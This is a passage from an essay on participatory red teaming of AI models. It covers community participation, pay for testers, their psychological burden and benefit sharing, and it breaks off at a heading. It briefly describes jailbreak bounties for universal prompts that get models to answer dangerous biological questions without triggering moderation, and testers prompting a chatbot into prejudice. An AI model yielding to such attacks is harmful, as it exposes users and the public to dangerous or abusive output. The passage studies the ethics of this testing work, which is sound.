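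Service providers know a lot about families, but they may depend on the county for contracts or referrals, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with officials that a parent who objects to the algorithm doesn't have. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that once the county counts service providers as "the community" and evaluates the system by its accuracy and racial disparities, a family's more basic challenge has no place in the official record.

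Other substitutes for affected people raise the same problem. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which educators stood in for children and policymakers summarised the views of the people their policies affected. Japan's six participants in the Singapore challenge came from two universities, a research institute, the national AI safety institute and a deep learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). They were well placed to test models in Japanese but much less able to say what offends an ethnic minority in Japan. The teams at the Queer in AI workshop were all attending an academic conference, and Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that people without technical training or the means to attend were less likely to have their views heard.

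Johnson and colleagues treat participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who shares their identity. A developer that takes this approach can learn from ten blind people but can't claim that blind people in general approved its product. To make that claim, it would need approval from a body that blind people had chosen and could replace, and even that body should tell the developer when its members disagree.

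### Participation without power

Critics argue that events like these let a developer look accountable while it keeps control. *The urban right to AI* describes how organisations can pick the community input they like and still set the agenda and own the result, which researchers call "participation-washing". Groves and colleagues found something similar at commercial AI labs, where public participation was piecemeal, gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

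On this view, a weak exercise can be worse than none. A developer facing complaints about racist images can point to the Black participants at its last red teaming event, and the public may assume that those participants approved the product. Dennler and colleagues suspect that audits can even help justify a system by leaving no room to ask whether it should exist.

Supporters answer that participants without formal power still find faults. The rubric study supports this. GPT-4o's rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circle on the drumhead that is essential to its tone. Participants from Tamil Nadu included the circle in their rubric, which revealed that every picture of the drum from DALL·E 3, Flux and Stable Diffusion lacked it. A developer could use that finding to improve its model whether or not the participants had a vote.

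People who take part can also learn something for themselves, even if the developer fixes no faults. At DEF CON, one student told Singh and colleagues that many of her peers planned to start generative AI projects when they returned to college. A cybersecurity practitioner valued such events because people who discover that they can get a model to output anything become slower to trust it.

Another reply is that people may not want power. Samantha, who helped organise a public event, told Singh and colleagues that the public doesn't care about the details of AI design and "they just want to be protected". That is probably true of many people. But somebody still has to decide what they need protection from, and the patients at the mosque may disagree with the developer about that.

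Some practitioners think that a little participation is better than nothing. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" in practice often meant two hours. Two hours may well be enough to find a chatbot's bad answer about fasting, and patients gain if the developer fixes it. But if the developer ignores the answer and advertises the event, patients may be worse off than with no participation, because they will trust the chatbot more than they should.

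A developer could address much of the criticism by saying beforehand which decisions the partner will make and by responding publicly to each finding. Suresh and colleagues explain that few are likely to do this voluntarily, because companies answer chiefly to shareholders and an advisory board of community members creates new opportunities for public criticism and regulation. *The urban right to AI* therefore argues for enforceable rights to take part, so that a community's role doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

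### Local depth and global scale

Some limits on participation would remain even if companies wanted to share power. A large language model is meant to work for almost everyone, while a community's knowledge is mostly about its own circumstances. Suresh and colleagues use the term "participatory ceiling" for the resulting limit on how much the people affected by a general-purpose model can shape it.

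In their example, a developer asks a high-school teacher whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. Her answer won't draw on much that she knows as a teacher. If the developer instead asks about a tutoring tool for her own classroom, she can say which pupils would misuse it and which would fall behind.

Suresh and colleagues propose dividing the work into three layers. The bottom layer is the general model. In the middle layer, organisations in one field, such as patient groups or unions, build shared datasets, tests and rules. In the top layer, people affected by a particular product decide whether and how to use it. For software that transcribes medical appointments, patient groups could pool recordings of different dialects, and Black midwives could help identify the risks to check for. A hospital could then use those shared tests, while its own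 patients and staff decided whether they wanted the software in the consulting room.

The patients' group at the mosque would fit well into this scheme. National diabetes organisations could maintain a common set of questions about medicines and fasting, to which the group could add its own. The group could also advise a local clinic on the chatbot.

However, Suresh and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, and local groups would still depend on the company that builds the general model. One model developer told Singh and colleagues that the people who know how to reduce harm work far upstream of the product, while those with the power to do it are far downstream. A clinic can turn the chatbot off, but it may not be able to correct what the underlying model has learned about gliclazide.

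Developers can also spread local knowledge by giving a community's rubric to an AI judge, which can score thousands of pictures. In the rubric study, GPT-4o's overall verdicts agreed with a human's for 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object, but it was too lenient on five of the six objects. It passed 17% of the pictures of the Chundan Vallam, all of which the human had rejected. It could detect whether a cane was white, but it often misjudged the shape of the boat's stern or the arrangement of dots in a braille cell. Newer models may do better, but until someone checks them against people who know the objects, a developer relying on an AI judge could report progress on pictures that the community would still reject.

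## What participants are paid and how they are protected

The diabetes nurse could reasonably ask the developer to pay her for the two weeks she spends on the chatbot, the training that lets her spot a dangerous dose, the faults she finds, and any distress the work causes her. Compensation is whatever a participant receives in return for time, skill, findings or burden, and it doesn't have to be money. The usual forms cover these four things very unevenly.

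| Form | Time | Skill | Results | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Yes | Through a higher rate | No | Only if distressing work earns more |
| Flat fee | Only if the job takes as long as planned | Through a larger fee | Only if the fee depends on them | Only if the organiser allowed for it |
| Prize or bounty | No | Only if it leads to a win | Yes | No |
| Credits, publicity or job prospects | Not in proportion | By building a reputation | If the tester may talk about them | No |

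Hourly pay compensates careful testers even when they find no faults. The developer still learns which areas they searched, whereas testers paid only for faults have no reason to report areas where they found none. Paying by the task can also distort the work, as when Anthropic's crowdworkers reused one template to complete more tasks.

A flat fee leaves the tester with the risk that the job takes longer than expected. In July 2026, Mercor, a vendor that finds contract workers for AI developers, advertised pay of $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task for a cybersecurity expert (*information security analyst*, 2026). That is about $88 to $108 an hour if a task takes 20 hours, and about $29 to $36 if it takes 60.

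Employers can also base pay partly on the burden of the work. In another advertisement for red teamers, Mercor said pay would depend on the expertise required and the sensitivity of the material.

### Money or credits

OpenAI promised to compensate every member of its Red Teaming Network who took part in a project. Gillespie and colleagues, however, write that AI companies reward outside experts with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars". API credits give the holder free access to a company's models through code.

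Both accounts could be true. Gillespie and colleagues wrote about several companies, and their examples include the experts who tested GPT-4 before the network existed. They did not survey what experts earned, so it's unclear how common unpaid work was. OpenAI's promise covered one network, and in its announcement the company did not give rates or say that the compensation would be cash.

Credits may be nearly as good as cash to the founder of a small software company who would have bought them anyway, but they are worth very little to a nurse. Publicity is worth less when the work is secret, and OpenAI warned network members that their projects might remain confidential indefinitely.

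### What contract testers earn

Job advertisements, many of them from Mercor, give some idea of current rates. The highest rate in the table below is from Mercor's *AI Security Analyst* (2026), which was open only to red teamers in the US, the UK and Canada. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* requires at least five years' professional experience, while its *AI Evaluation*, for people who judge a model's behaviour, requires no annotation experience. Other Mercor advertisements require a second language: Swedish for *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026), Urdu for *AI Safety Expert* and Hindi for *AI Red-Teamer*. In 2025, Trajectory Labs sought a contractor to test a leading AI lab's unreleased products full time for two months.

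| Work | Hourly pay | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming in the US, UK or Canada | $50–$111 | Mercor, March 2026 |
| Judging model behaviour in the US, UK or Canada | $47–$90 | Mercor, undated |
| Red teaming with five years' experience | $70–$84 | Mercor, undated |
| Red teaming on a two-month contract | $50–$80 | Trajectory Labs, 2025 |
| Red teaming in English and Swedish | $48–$62 | Mercor, August 2026 |
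| Red teaming in English and Urdu | $20–$22 | Mercor, undated |
| Red teaming in English and Hindi, in India | $13.87 | Mercor, undated repost |

The Swedish and Urdu jobs are almost the same. Both are remote, were listed under Toronto on Canadian job sites, and require previous red teaming experience, but the Swedish speaker would earn more than twice as much. If both testers live in Toronto, the cost of living can't explain the gap. Mercor may have expected Urdu speakers to apply from poorer countries, or had many more of them to choose from. In April 2026, xAI's *AI Tutor* (2026) offered Urdu speakers $35 to $45 an hour for work on training data. That is a different job, but it suggests that at least one AI company was willing to pay Urdu speakers much more.

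Mercor hires its red teamers as independent contractors and can shorten a project or end it early, so they may earn a high advertised hourly rate for only a few weeks.

The advertisements also show only what workers receive, while the developer may pay the vendor far more. The difference was large in an earlier case from data labelling. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had taken home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text, which OpenAI used to build a filter for ChatGPT. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, had contracts with OpenAI that set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Those workers read and labelled text but did not attack a model. The rates in the table are much higher, but they come from a handful of advertisements and don't cover vendors that don't advertise.

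### Bounties and contests

The largest sums go to people who win bounties. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical flaws in its security (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The security company Gray Swan has put up $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading models, or get past their safeguards (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

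OpenAI also runs a bounty for biological misuse. Entrants look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to answer a whole set of dangerous questions without triggering moderation. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first entrant to do this for ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for five questions. OpenAI (2026) later doubled the reward to $50,000. Smaller awards for partial success have been at the company's discretion.

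Under the April terms, someone who found a universal jailbreak a day after the winner was not entitled to any money. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts and findings, so they couldn't easily use the discovery to build a reputation either.

Typical earnings can be very low even when the prizes look generous. Suppose 500 people each spend ten hours competing for a company's $10,000 prize pool. They work 5,000 hours in total, for an average of $2 an hour. If the ten best entrants share the pool equally, they each earn $100 an hour and the other 490 earn nothing. Paying everyone $20 an hour would cost the company $100,000.

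Some of the 5,000 hours will be wasted, because many entrants will find the same faults and others will find none. The company would have to pay for those hours if it hired the testers, but in a contest they go unpaid. Some entrants may be happy with that because they enjoy the puzzle or want the practice. If the company also paid $100 for each serious entry, those entrants would be sure of $10 an hour, and the company would spend up to $50,000 more.

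### Testing for prejudice against oneself

A developer that wants to pay participants for the burden of red teaming needs to know roughly how great that burden is. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* offers some of the most direct evidence. Kim, Jo and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans assume that people from these universities are less able, and this prejudice can affect hiring, dating and marriage.

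Each participant received $38 for an online session of 120 to 150 minutes, or about $15 to $19 an hour. They spent 45 minutes of the session trying to get a chatbot to express prejudice against people like themselves. They counted 52 of their 82 attempts as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. They filled in psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

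| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | – | 0.24 |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | – | 0.71 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Collective self-esteem is how much people value their own group and how much they think others value it.

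The rises in distress and negative emotions are very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in collective self-esteem is less certain, because its p-value of 0.049 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six outcomes. The result for individual self-esteem doesn't show that it stayed the same, because a study of 20 people could easily miss a small fall.

In interviews, participants described feeling proud and hurt at once. One said her attack worked so well that it made her angry. Several took the chatbot's prejudice as evidence of what other people secretly thought, because they knew it had learned from vast amounts of human writing. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a sense that their future might not turn out well.

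Some participants found it comforting when the chatbot refused to insult them. But one man, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed that he had repeatedly used his own experience to try to get the chatbot to call him inferior.

Many participants also found the work empowering. They said they had turned painful experiences into a skill, learned how easily a chatbot could be prompted to express prejudice, and come to see themselves as protecting others. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. However, they were speaking to the research team that had run the session and may have wanted to be polite.

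The study had no comparison group, such as people testing for prejudice against a group they didn't belong to, so it can't show how much of the distress came from being the target of the prejudice. Kim and colleagues also didn't check whether the distress lasted, and they studied only one stereotype in one country. They turned away seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma, so a campaign that skipped this screening might cause more harm than the study's averages suggest.

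### Screening, stopping and recovering

Kim and colleagues worked with a counselling psychologist to protect their participants. The recruitment notice warned that the study might involve offensive material about applicants' education. The researchers then used a questionnaire to screen for symptoms such as disturbed sleep and constant alertness, and gave information about counselling to the people they turned away. Before each session, they explained the risks again aloud and went ahead only if the participant still agreed.

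Participants could pause or stop at any time and still receive the full $38. One ended the task ten minutes early. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress and were ready to end the session. After the task, participants did a five-minute breathing exercise and had a debriefing, in which the researchers explained that discomfort was a normal reaction. They also received contact details for free counselling, available for a week.

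Nobody reported lasting distress to the researchers, but Kim and colleagues didn't test the safeguards separately, so it's unclear which of them worked, or whether any did. Participants also completed the second set of questionnaires before the breathing exercise and the debriefing, so the scores don't measure the effect of either.

The right to stop with full pay is especially important for people who need the money. Crowdworkers paid per completed task lose income if they stop, and contest entrants lose the chance of a prize. Safeguards also take time. Testing filled less than 40% of the Korean session, though part of the rest was a research interview. If a vendor paid only for time spent writing prompts, testers would not be paid for the time they need to recover.

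Informed consent requires workers to know what they are agreeing to, but workers and task designers disagree about how much to disclose. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held individual design sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three representatives of crowdwork platforms. The workers wanted clear, specific warnings. Task designers worried that too much detail would deter people, and platform representatives wanted to protect workers without intervening much or shrinking the workforce.

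If a detailed warning would make workers refuse a task, that's a strong reason to give it. But research cited by Qian and colleagues suggests that warnings can themselves make people anxious, particularly those who have been through trauma. One option Qian's team showed workers was a filter for particular kinds of content, such as cyberbullying, which would let them avoid a subject that troubles them without giving up all sensitive tasks. In an advertisement for one Urdu project, Mercor promised to tell testers the topics before showing them any content, make the more sensitive work optional and provide wellness resources. These promises are sensible, but the advertisement can't show whether the company kept them.

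Testers may have to write as a racist or a child abuser would, and warnings don't help much with the strain of doing so. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues say in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that this role-play can do a kind of harm that looking at bad material does not. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants knew that she wasn't real, but they still showed physical signs of stress, even when she communicated only by text.

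Pendse and colleagues propose safeguards for red teamers based on those in other jobs. Actors "de-role" after a performance, using small routines to separate themselves from the character. A red teamer could similarly use a separate account for attacks and log out of it at the end of the day. Managers can vary therapists' caseloads so that no one sees the same kind of suffering all week, and some newsrooms have a colleague who knows the work and can recognise when a photographer is struggling. Suggestions for content moderators, who also see disturbing material every day, include paid peer supporters and confidential care from a provider separate from the employer.

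Moderators also felt better about their work when they knew it had helped someone. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend telling red teamers which safety features resulted from their findings. So organisations have a reason to report back besides the courtesy they owe to people like the nurse.

Offering a counsellor is not enough on its own. In one study of moderators that Pendse and colleagues describe, distress was lower among those who talked to colleagues and those who had mental health services available, but not among those who used the services. This doesn't show that counselling fails, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek help. Other moderators avoided counsellors because they feared that their employer would find out, or that what they described would traumatise the counsellor. Gillespie and colleagues therefore doubt that some organisers should be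 reassured that nobody used the therapists on call at their event.

Close monitoring is also easier to justify in a single research session than in a job. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance. A contractor who hopes for more work also has good reason to hide her distress from whoever is monitoring her. Pendse and colleagues want contracts to be less precarious. They also suggest a professional body across companies, similar to the American actors' union, that could negotiate time for debriefing and help contractors get health insurance. One moderator without adequate insurance had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist.

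Most of this advice rests on comparisons with other occupations, and nobody has shown how well it works for red teamers. Some of it is so easy to adopt that a developer needn't wait for a trial. For example, a non-disclosure agreement could state plainly that testers may talk to anyone about how the work made them feel, as long as they don't reveal what they found.

### Equal pay or local rates

The difference in pay between the Swedish and Urdu advertisements raises the question of whether everyone in a campaign should earn the same. The developer gains as much from finding a serious fault in Urdu as from finding an equally serious one in Swedish, and reading abusive text is no less unpleasant in Urdu. If the two testers do the same work for different pay, the difference mostly reflects what each was willing to accept.

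Paying local rates does buy more testing for the same budget. At $21 an hour, $21,000 buys 1,000 hours of testing in Urdu, but at $55, the middle of the Swedish range, it buys about 380. Urdu speakers who use the chatbot might benefit from the extra testing. A very high rate could also draw nurses or teachers in a poor country away from jobs where people need them, though a few hours of red teaming a year is unlikely to do that.

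A developer that needs equal hours in both languages could pay each tester $38 an hour for the same total cost. The Swedish speaker might refuse, and the developer would then have to spend more or accept unequal pay. Even then, it should pay every tester at least a decent wage for the place where they live, since a tester in Toronto faces the same rent whichever language she speaks.

### Experience without credentials

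A developer might pay a nurse $100 an hour and give a patient from a mosque a $25 gift card for the same session. The nurse has years of training and could have earned money elsewhere in that time. The patient knows how it feels when a chatbot keeps telling you not to fast, but no comparable market sets a price for that knowledge.

*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that community members are experts on their own experience and that projects must compensate them in a way that respects them as partners. Compensation may take a form other than money, and anyone who significantly shapes a project should also receive credit in its publications. Kim and colleagues think pay should reflect the mental effort, emotional labour and lived expertise of people who test for prejudice against themselves. They paid $15 to $19 an hour, which shows that even careful researchers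 may pay far less than vendors offer for technical skill.

The developer could pay everyone in the session the same rate and pay the nurse extra for checking the medical answers afterwards. The nurse would still earn more overall, but the patient would not earn less for the same two hours.

### High pay, low pay and no pay

Generous payment can lead people who badly need money to accept work they would otherwise refuse, and to hide symptoms of trauma to pass the screening. Mercor's policy of tying pay partly to the sensitivity of the material makes this more likely, because it gives the poorest workers the strongest reason to choose the most disturbing projects, even if those projects are optional.

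If developers cut the pay for distressing red teaming, poor people would still take the work and would earn less for the same distress. It is better to keep the pay and reduce the pressure to continue. A tester who can leave after ten minutes with her full fee has much less reason to endure another hour. A developer could also offer milder work at the same rate to anyone it screens out. Testers should be able to agree to a session without agreeing to every later use of what they write.

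Some people want to volunteer. The students at DEF CON learned about AI and took ideas back to their colleges. The Korean participants, though paid, also valued what they had learned and the chance to help others. Telling such people that they can't work for free would be patronising. Volunteering for a charity that publishes its results for everyone also seems quite different from giving a company free labour.

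Unpaid red teaming is harder to defend when a profitable developer keeps the findings and would otherwise have hired someone. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation for red teaming can easily become exploitative. Not paying people also limits who can attend, since a parent who would need to pay for childcare is less likely to come than a student with a free weekend. The developer could offer everyone a fee and let people decline or donate it. A fee would not settle whether participants should also receive a share of later profits.

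### Whether payment buys the answer

A tester paid by the developer may be slower to report something the developer doesn't want to hear. OpenAI asked for network members without conflicts of interest, but its payments to them could create one.

How much a tester would lose if the company stopped using them varies widely. A network member who works five hours a year at, say, $100 an hour would lose $500 a year. A contractor on the terms that Trajectory Labs advertised could lose a two-month renewal worth between $17,500 and $28,000 for about 350 hours' work. Unpaid experts aren't necessarily more independent, because someone who hopes for a job at the company may have more to lose than someone who received a modest fee.

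The form of payment influences which way testers' findings are biased. A bounty hunter has a reason to exaggerate a fault. A contractor who wants her contract renewed has a reason to keep finding small faults, but just before a launch the client may prefer not to hear about a serious one. A fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings avoids the incentive to exaggerate, and payment in advance would help with the contractor's incentives, but neither guarantees that the company will hire her again.

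One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees suggested public or philanthropic funding. This would make testers less dependent on the company, but governments and charities have their own interests. A government may care much more about biological weapons than about what a chatbot tells Muslim patients, and a charity may depend on donors whose wealth comes from AI. Public money doesn't guarantee access either, as the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly found with OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models.

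Developers could also pay into a common fund, with an independent body choosing the testers and setting their fees. The companies would still pay to test their own products, but none could punish a tester by withholding her next contract. The body would need enough money to pay testers even when they find nothing, and its own right of access to the models. Without that right, a company could still block a tester it disliked by refusing her access.

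## Benefit sharing beyond payment

The developer pays the diabetes nurse for two weeks, but it may use the test set built from her prompts for years. Benefit sharing gives contributors or their community part of the later gains from what they contributed. Compensation is for what the nurse gave at the time, and the developer owes it even if the chatbot never makes money. A share of later gains could be worth a lot or nothing, depending on how the product does. A $25,000 bounty is compensation because the company pays the same amount whatever it later makes from the fix.

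The idea of benefit sharing comes from research on plants, medicines and human genes. According to *Is benefit sharing with research participants lawful in South Africa?*, it has no universally accepted definition, partly because many of its advocates argue that it is necessary without examining what it means. Schroeder (2019), in *Benefit Sharing*, distinguishes two versions. Fairness in exchange gives a claim only to people who contributed, such as a nurse who worked with a red team. Distributive fairness extends the claim to everyone who could gain from science, whether or not they took part, including a patient in Jakarta who has never heard of the red team.

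| Form | What it could mean for the health chatbot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties | Testers receive a percentage of sales | The product may earn very little |
| Free access | Testers and their community get the paid version at no charge | Worthless to people who can't get online or don't want a chatbot |
| Training and local capacity | The developer teaches the patients' group to run its own tests | The people it trains may leave |
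| Authorship | Testers become co-authors of published research | Worth more to academics than to patients |
| Community fund | The developer pays for diabetes education at mosques | Somebody has to control the money |
| Safer product | The chatbot stops giving dangerous advice about fasting | Contributors gain no more than anyone else |

Medical researchers have long argued about giving participants free access to what they helped test. Since 2000, the Declaration of Helsinki, the main ethical guide for medical research, has called in various wordings for patients to keep receiving a treatment that worked in their trial. The 2008 version entitled them to share any benefits of the study, but Schroeder notes that the 2013 version dropped that phrase and kept only access to the treatment. The drug company Roche has promised continued access, with exceptions such as when the patient's insurance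 covers the drug or the company has stopped developing it. An AI developer could copy this policy cheaply, since a free chatbot account costs far less than years of medicine.

Information is an even cheaper benefit to provide. In 2000, an ethics committee on human genome research recommended that all participants at least be told the general results and receive some sign of appreciation. The nurse would probably receive neither.

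### Whether a better model is reward enough

Developers often treat the improved model as the community's reward. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The community's input makes the model represent or serve its members better.
2. Members can use the better model, or they gain when other people use it.
3. Their gains outweigh any harm the improvement does them.
4. So the community benefits from taking part, even if nobody receives more than a fee.

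In *Provocation*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) test this reasoning on an invented case. Thuy, a cultural activist in Vietnam, labels photographs of Vietnamese cultural objects so that a technology company can train and evaluate an image generator. The company pays her once and gives her no control over the data or the model.

Even the first premise is uncertain, because researchers don't fully understand how to turn a community's feedback into better pictures. If the pictures do improve but the company puts the generator behind a paywall, Thuy's neighbours will have to pay for an improvement that her work made possible. Others may have unreliable internet connections or be unable to use the interface. Bondi and colleagues recommend judging AI projects by the capabilities approach, which measures people's welfare by what they are really able to do and be. By that measure, the generator doesn't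 improve the welfare of people who can't access it.

Thuy might still gain if other people use the generator. An advertising agency could use it to show accurate pictures of Vietnamese life to millions of viewers. But Dalal and colleagues cite media scholars who found that better representation alone doesn't improve a group's material circumstances. Some Vietnamese consultants could lose income if a textbook publisher that used to pay them generates its own illustrations instead. Realistic pictures also make it easier to impersonate Vietnamese people, spread misinformation about them or depict them in violent and sexual scenes. The company could restrict such uses, but that might reduce its profits.

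Dalal and colleagues say that the case is speculative. They based it on their experience as AI researchers, and it shows how the reasoning could fail but not how often it does.

Johnson and colleagues' study of cultural rubrics partly supports the first premise. Participants saw pictures from two image generators, but the finished rubrics also revealed faults in others. GPT Image-1, for example, tended to add decorations to the mridangam that don't belong there. A community's judgment can therefore stay useful long after a one-hour workshop, for which the researchers paid £75 in Britain and 500 rupees in India. The support is only partial because finding a fault in a new model doesn't fix it.

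A case about synthetic voices counts against the third premise, because the people an improvement was supposed to help judged that they were better off without it. Queer researchers noticed that voice-cloning tools copied gay speakers less well than others. They decided against trying to close the gap because better clones might help people mock, surveil or exploit gay speakers.

The third premise is stronger for most red teaming than for Thuy's work, because she helps a model produce something new, while red teamers usually help stop it from producing something bad. Correcting the advice about gliclazide doesn't help anyone impersonate a diabetic and is unlikely to put a nurse out of work. Paywalls and access are still problems, though, because if the developer corrects only the paid version, poorer patients will keep getting the dangerous answer.

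### Plants and traditional knowledge

The best-developed rules on benefit sharing concern genetic resources, such as a plant that a company turns into a medicine. Until the 1990s, companies mostly took these resources on a first-come, first-served basis. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised that states have authority over the genetic resources in their territory. States could expect a fair share of the benefits in return for giving others access.

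The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources*, adopted in 2010, gives the details. Normally, a user needs the informed consent of the country that provides the resource before starting work. The two sides then agree on terms, which can cover later use by third parties and what happens if the user's intentions change. Governments must also take steps to ensure that Indigenous and local communities consent to the use of their traditional knowledge and share in the benefits. An annex lists possible benefits, from royalties and joint ownership of patents to training, research results and social recognition. It also includes salaries and up-front payments, so the protocol separates benefit sharing from compensation less sharply.

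*Challenges of Justice in the Context of Plant Genetic Resources* calls "fair and equitable", the standard for benefit sharing, undefined and vague. In practice, the parties negotiate a percentage. The San, an Indigenous people of southern Africa, have one of the better-known agreements. A South African company, HG&H Pharmaceuticals, developed Zembrin, an extract for anxiety and stress, from a plant that people in the Namaqualand region traditionally used. In 2008, the company agreed to pay 5% of sales into a trust fund for the San and another 1% for the use of a San logo. The San Council, which negotiated the deal, promised half of this income to the Namaqualand communities where the early research took place. On sales of $1 million, the company would pay $60,000, of which $30,000 would go to Namaqualand.

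Schroeder reported in 2019 that the company had paid every year, but she calls the agreement one of few successes. The San also had to wait more than a decade for it. The company's founder visited Namaqualand in 1995, and a patent application followed soon after the plant's active components were isolated in 1996.

A larger agreement covers rooibos, a South African herbal tea. The San Council claimed a share in 2010, and the National Khoisan Council later joined the claim. According to the University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos*, the tea industry negotiated because it feared it would otherwise lose its licence to operate. Under the 2019 agreement, the industry owes a levy of 1.5% of the price that processors pay farmers. The South African government reported that the levy raised just over 12.2 million rand in its first year, which the government split equally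 between two community trusts.

The money didn't reach everyone with a claim to it. *SA's small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough* (Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives, 2025) puts the levy at about $700,000 a year and the small farmers' share at 5%, or about $35,000. These farmers also have to contribute to the levy, because they grow the tea. Many had no part in the negotiations. Some don't accept the authority of the government-recognised councils, and others don't identify as Khoi-San. The agreement recognised the San and Khoi contribution for the first time and produced a regular income, but it didn't change who owns the industry, and white-dominated businesses still grow about 93% of the tea.

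Red-teaming findings differ from plants in ways that weaken a contributor's claim. Zembrin is made from an extract of one particular plant and couldn't exist without it, whereas the health chatbot would exist without the nurse, whose finding is one of thousands that shaped it. The commercial value of her finding also comes mostly from preventing accidents, and that value doesn't appear in the accounts. Most importantly, no treaty gives Muslim patients authority over knowledge of how a chatbot fails them.

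Digital genetic data is a closer parallel. Once scientists have sequenced a plant's genes, a company can download the sequence from a public database, combine it with millions of others and never touch the plant. A prompt is just as easy to copy and as hard to trace in the finished product. In 2024, governments responded by creating the voluntary Cali Fund and asking companies that use such data to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. The fund's designers said it might raise a billion dollars a year, but The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reported that it had collected $7,085 from three small companies in its first 20 months. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the draft decision put to governments at their October meeting, kept the suggested rates and proposed another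 working group.

When payment is voluntary, a company can reasonably ask why it should pay if its competitors don't, and an AI developer would have the same excuse. But the failure of a voluntary fund doesn't prove that mandatory payments would work for AI.

### Te Hiku Media and Indigenous data governance

Indigenous data governance puts more weight on authority than on money. Carroll and colleagues summarised its aims as the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that even a fully open dataset can violate a community's authority. For example, some Indigenous communities let only certain people see particular images, so a researcher who publishes those images wrongs the community even without earning anything.

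Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put these ideas into practice. The charity belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public radio service. By 2017, it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how Te Hiku Media worked with a local data company to build Kaituhi, an automatic transcription tool for the Māori language.

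The tool needed recordings of many kinds of speakers. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read phrases aloud and produced over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. They recorded under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku gives other organisations access to the data only if they respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to and pass any benefits back to Māori people. The Kaituhi terms from Te Hiku (formally Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika) also forbid using the tool to build rival Māori datasets or language models.

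The people who contributed to this project are much more likely to benefit than Thuy. Their own institution owns the tool and built it to solve a problem they had. The skills and software have also led to more work. New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, has funded a project in which Te Hiku will use its speech tools to bring Māori knowledge into climate research.

The model still depends on public money. The seven-year government grant for Papa Reo, Te Hiku's main language-technology project, began in 2020 and is close to its end as of late 2026. Enforcement is also uncertain, because a small charity would struggle to prove that a large developer had trained on its recordings.

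A red team could borrow some of these terms. The patients' group at the mosque might let the developer use its questions about fasting to test health products, but not to advertise those products or train an unrelated model. Copying the strictest terms wouldn't make sense. Te Hiku keeps rivals out to protect its language, but patients are safer if every developer can test its chatbot with the group's questions.

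### Licences, resale and authorship

Lawyers on the Licensing African Datasets project have been designing licences that return more of the benefit from datasets to African citizens and companies. Under the scheme that Dalal and colleagues describe, users in rich countries might pay for a dataset or accept tighter restrictions, while African users would get easier terms, so a start-up in Accra could afford the data. It is hard to decide which terms should apply when a company from a rich country opens an office in Africa.

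Time magazine reported in 2023 that Karya, an Indian non-profit, paid at least $5 an hour for work such as recording speech in Indian languages, and gave workers the proceeds whenever it resold their data. Because these later payments depend on sales of the dataset, nobody has to trace a recording through a finished model. The arrangement would do less for red teamers, because developers usually keep red-team findings secret and so do not resell them.

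Community research projects more often share credit. The team behind Aya, a multilingual dataset, defined authorship broadly so that people who contributed data could become authors of the paper. Several other projects, including the earlier one on African machine translation, did something similar. Authorship can help a student get a job or a research grant, but it does much less for a retired patient and is no use to a tester who needs to stay anonymous.

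All these arrangements, including Te Hiku's, mainly concern data for building language technology. The rubric study is about evaluation, but its participants received a flat payment. There is therefore hardly any practical experience of giving red teamers a share of later gains, and the case for doing so rests largely on reasoning from other fields.

### What a royalty would pay

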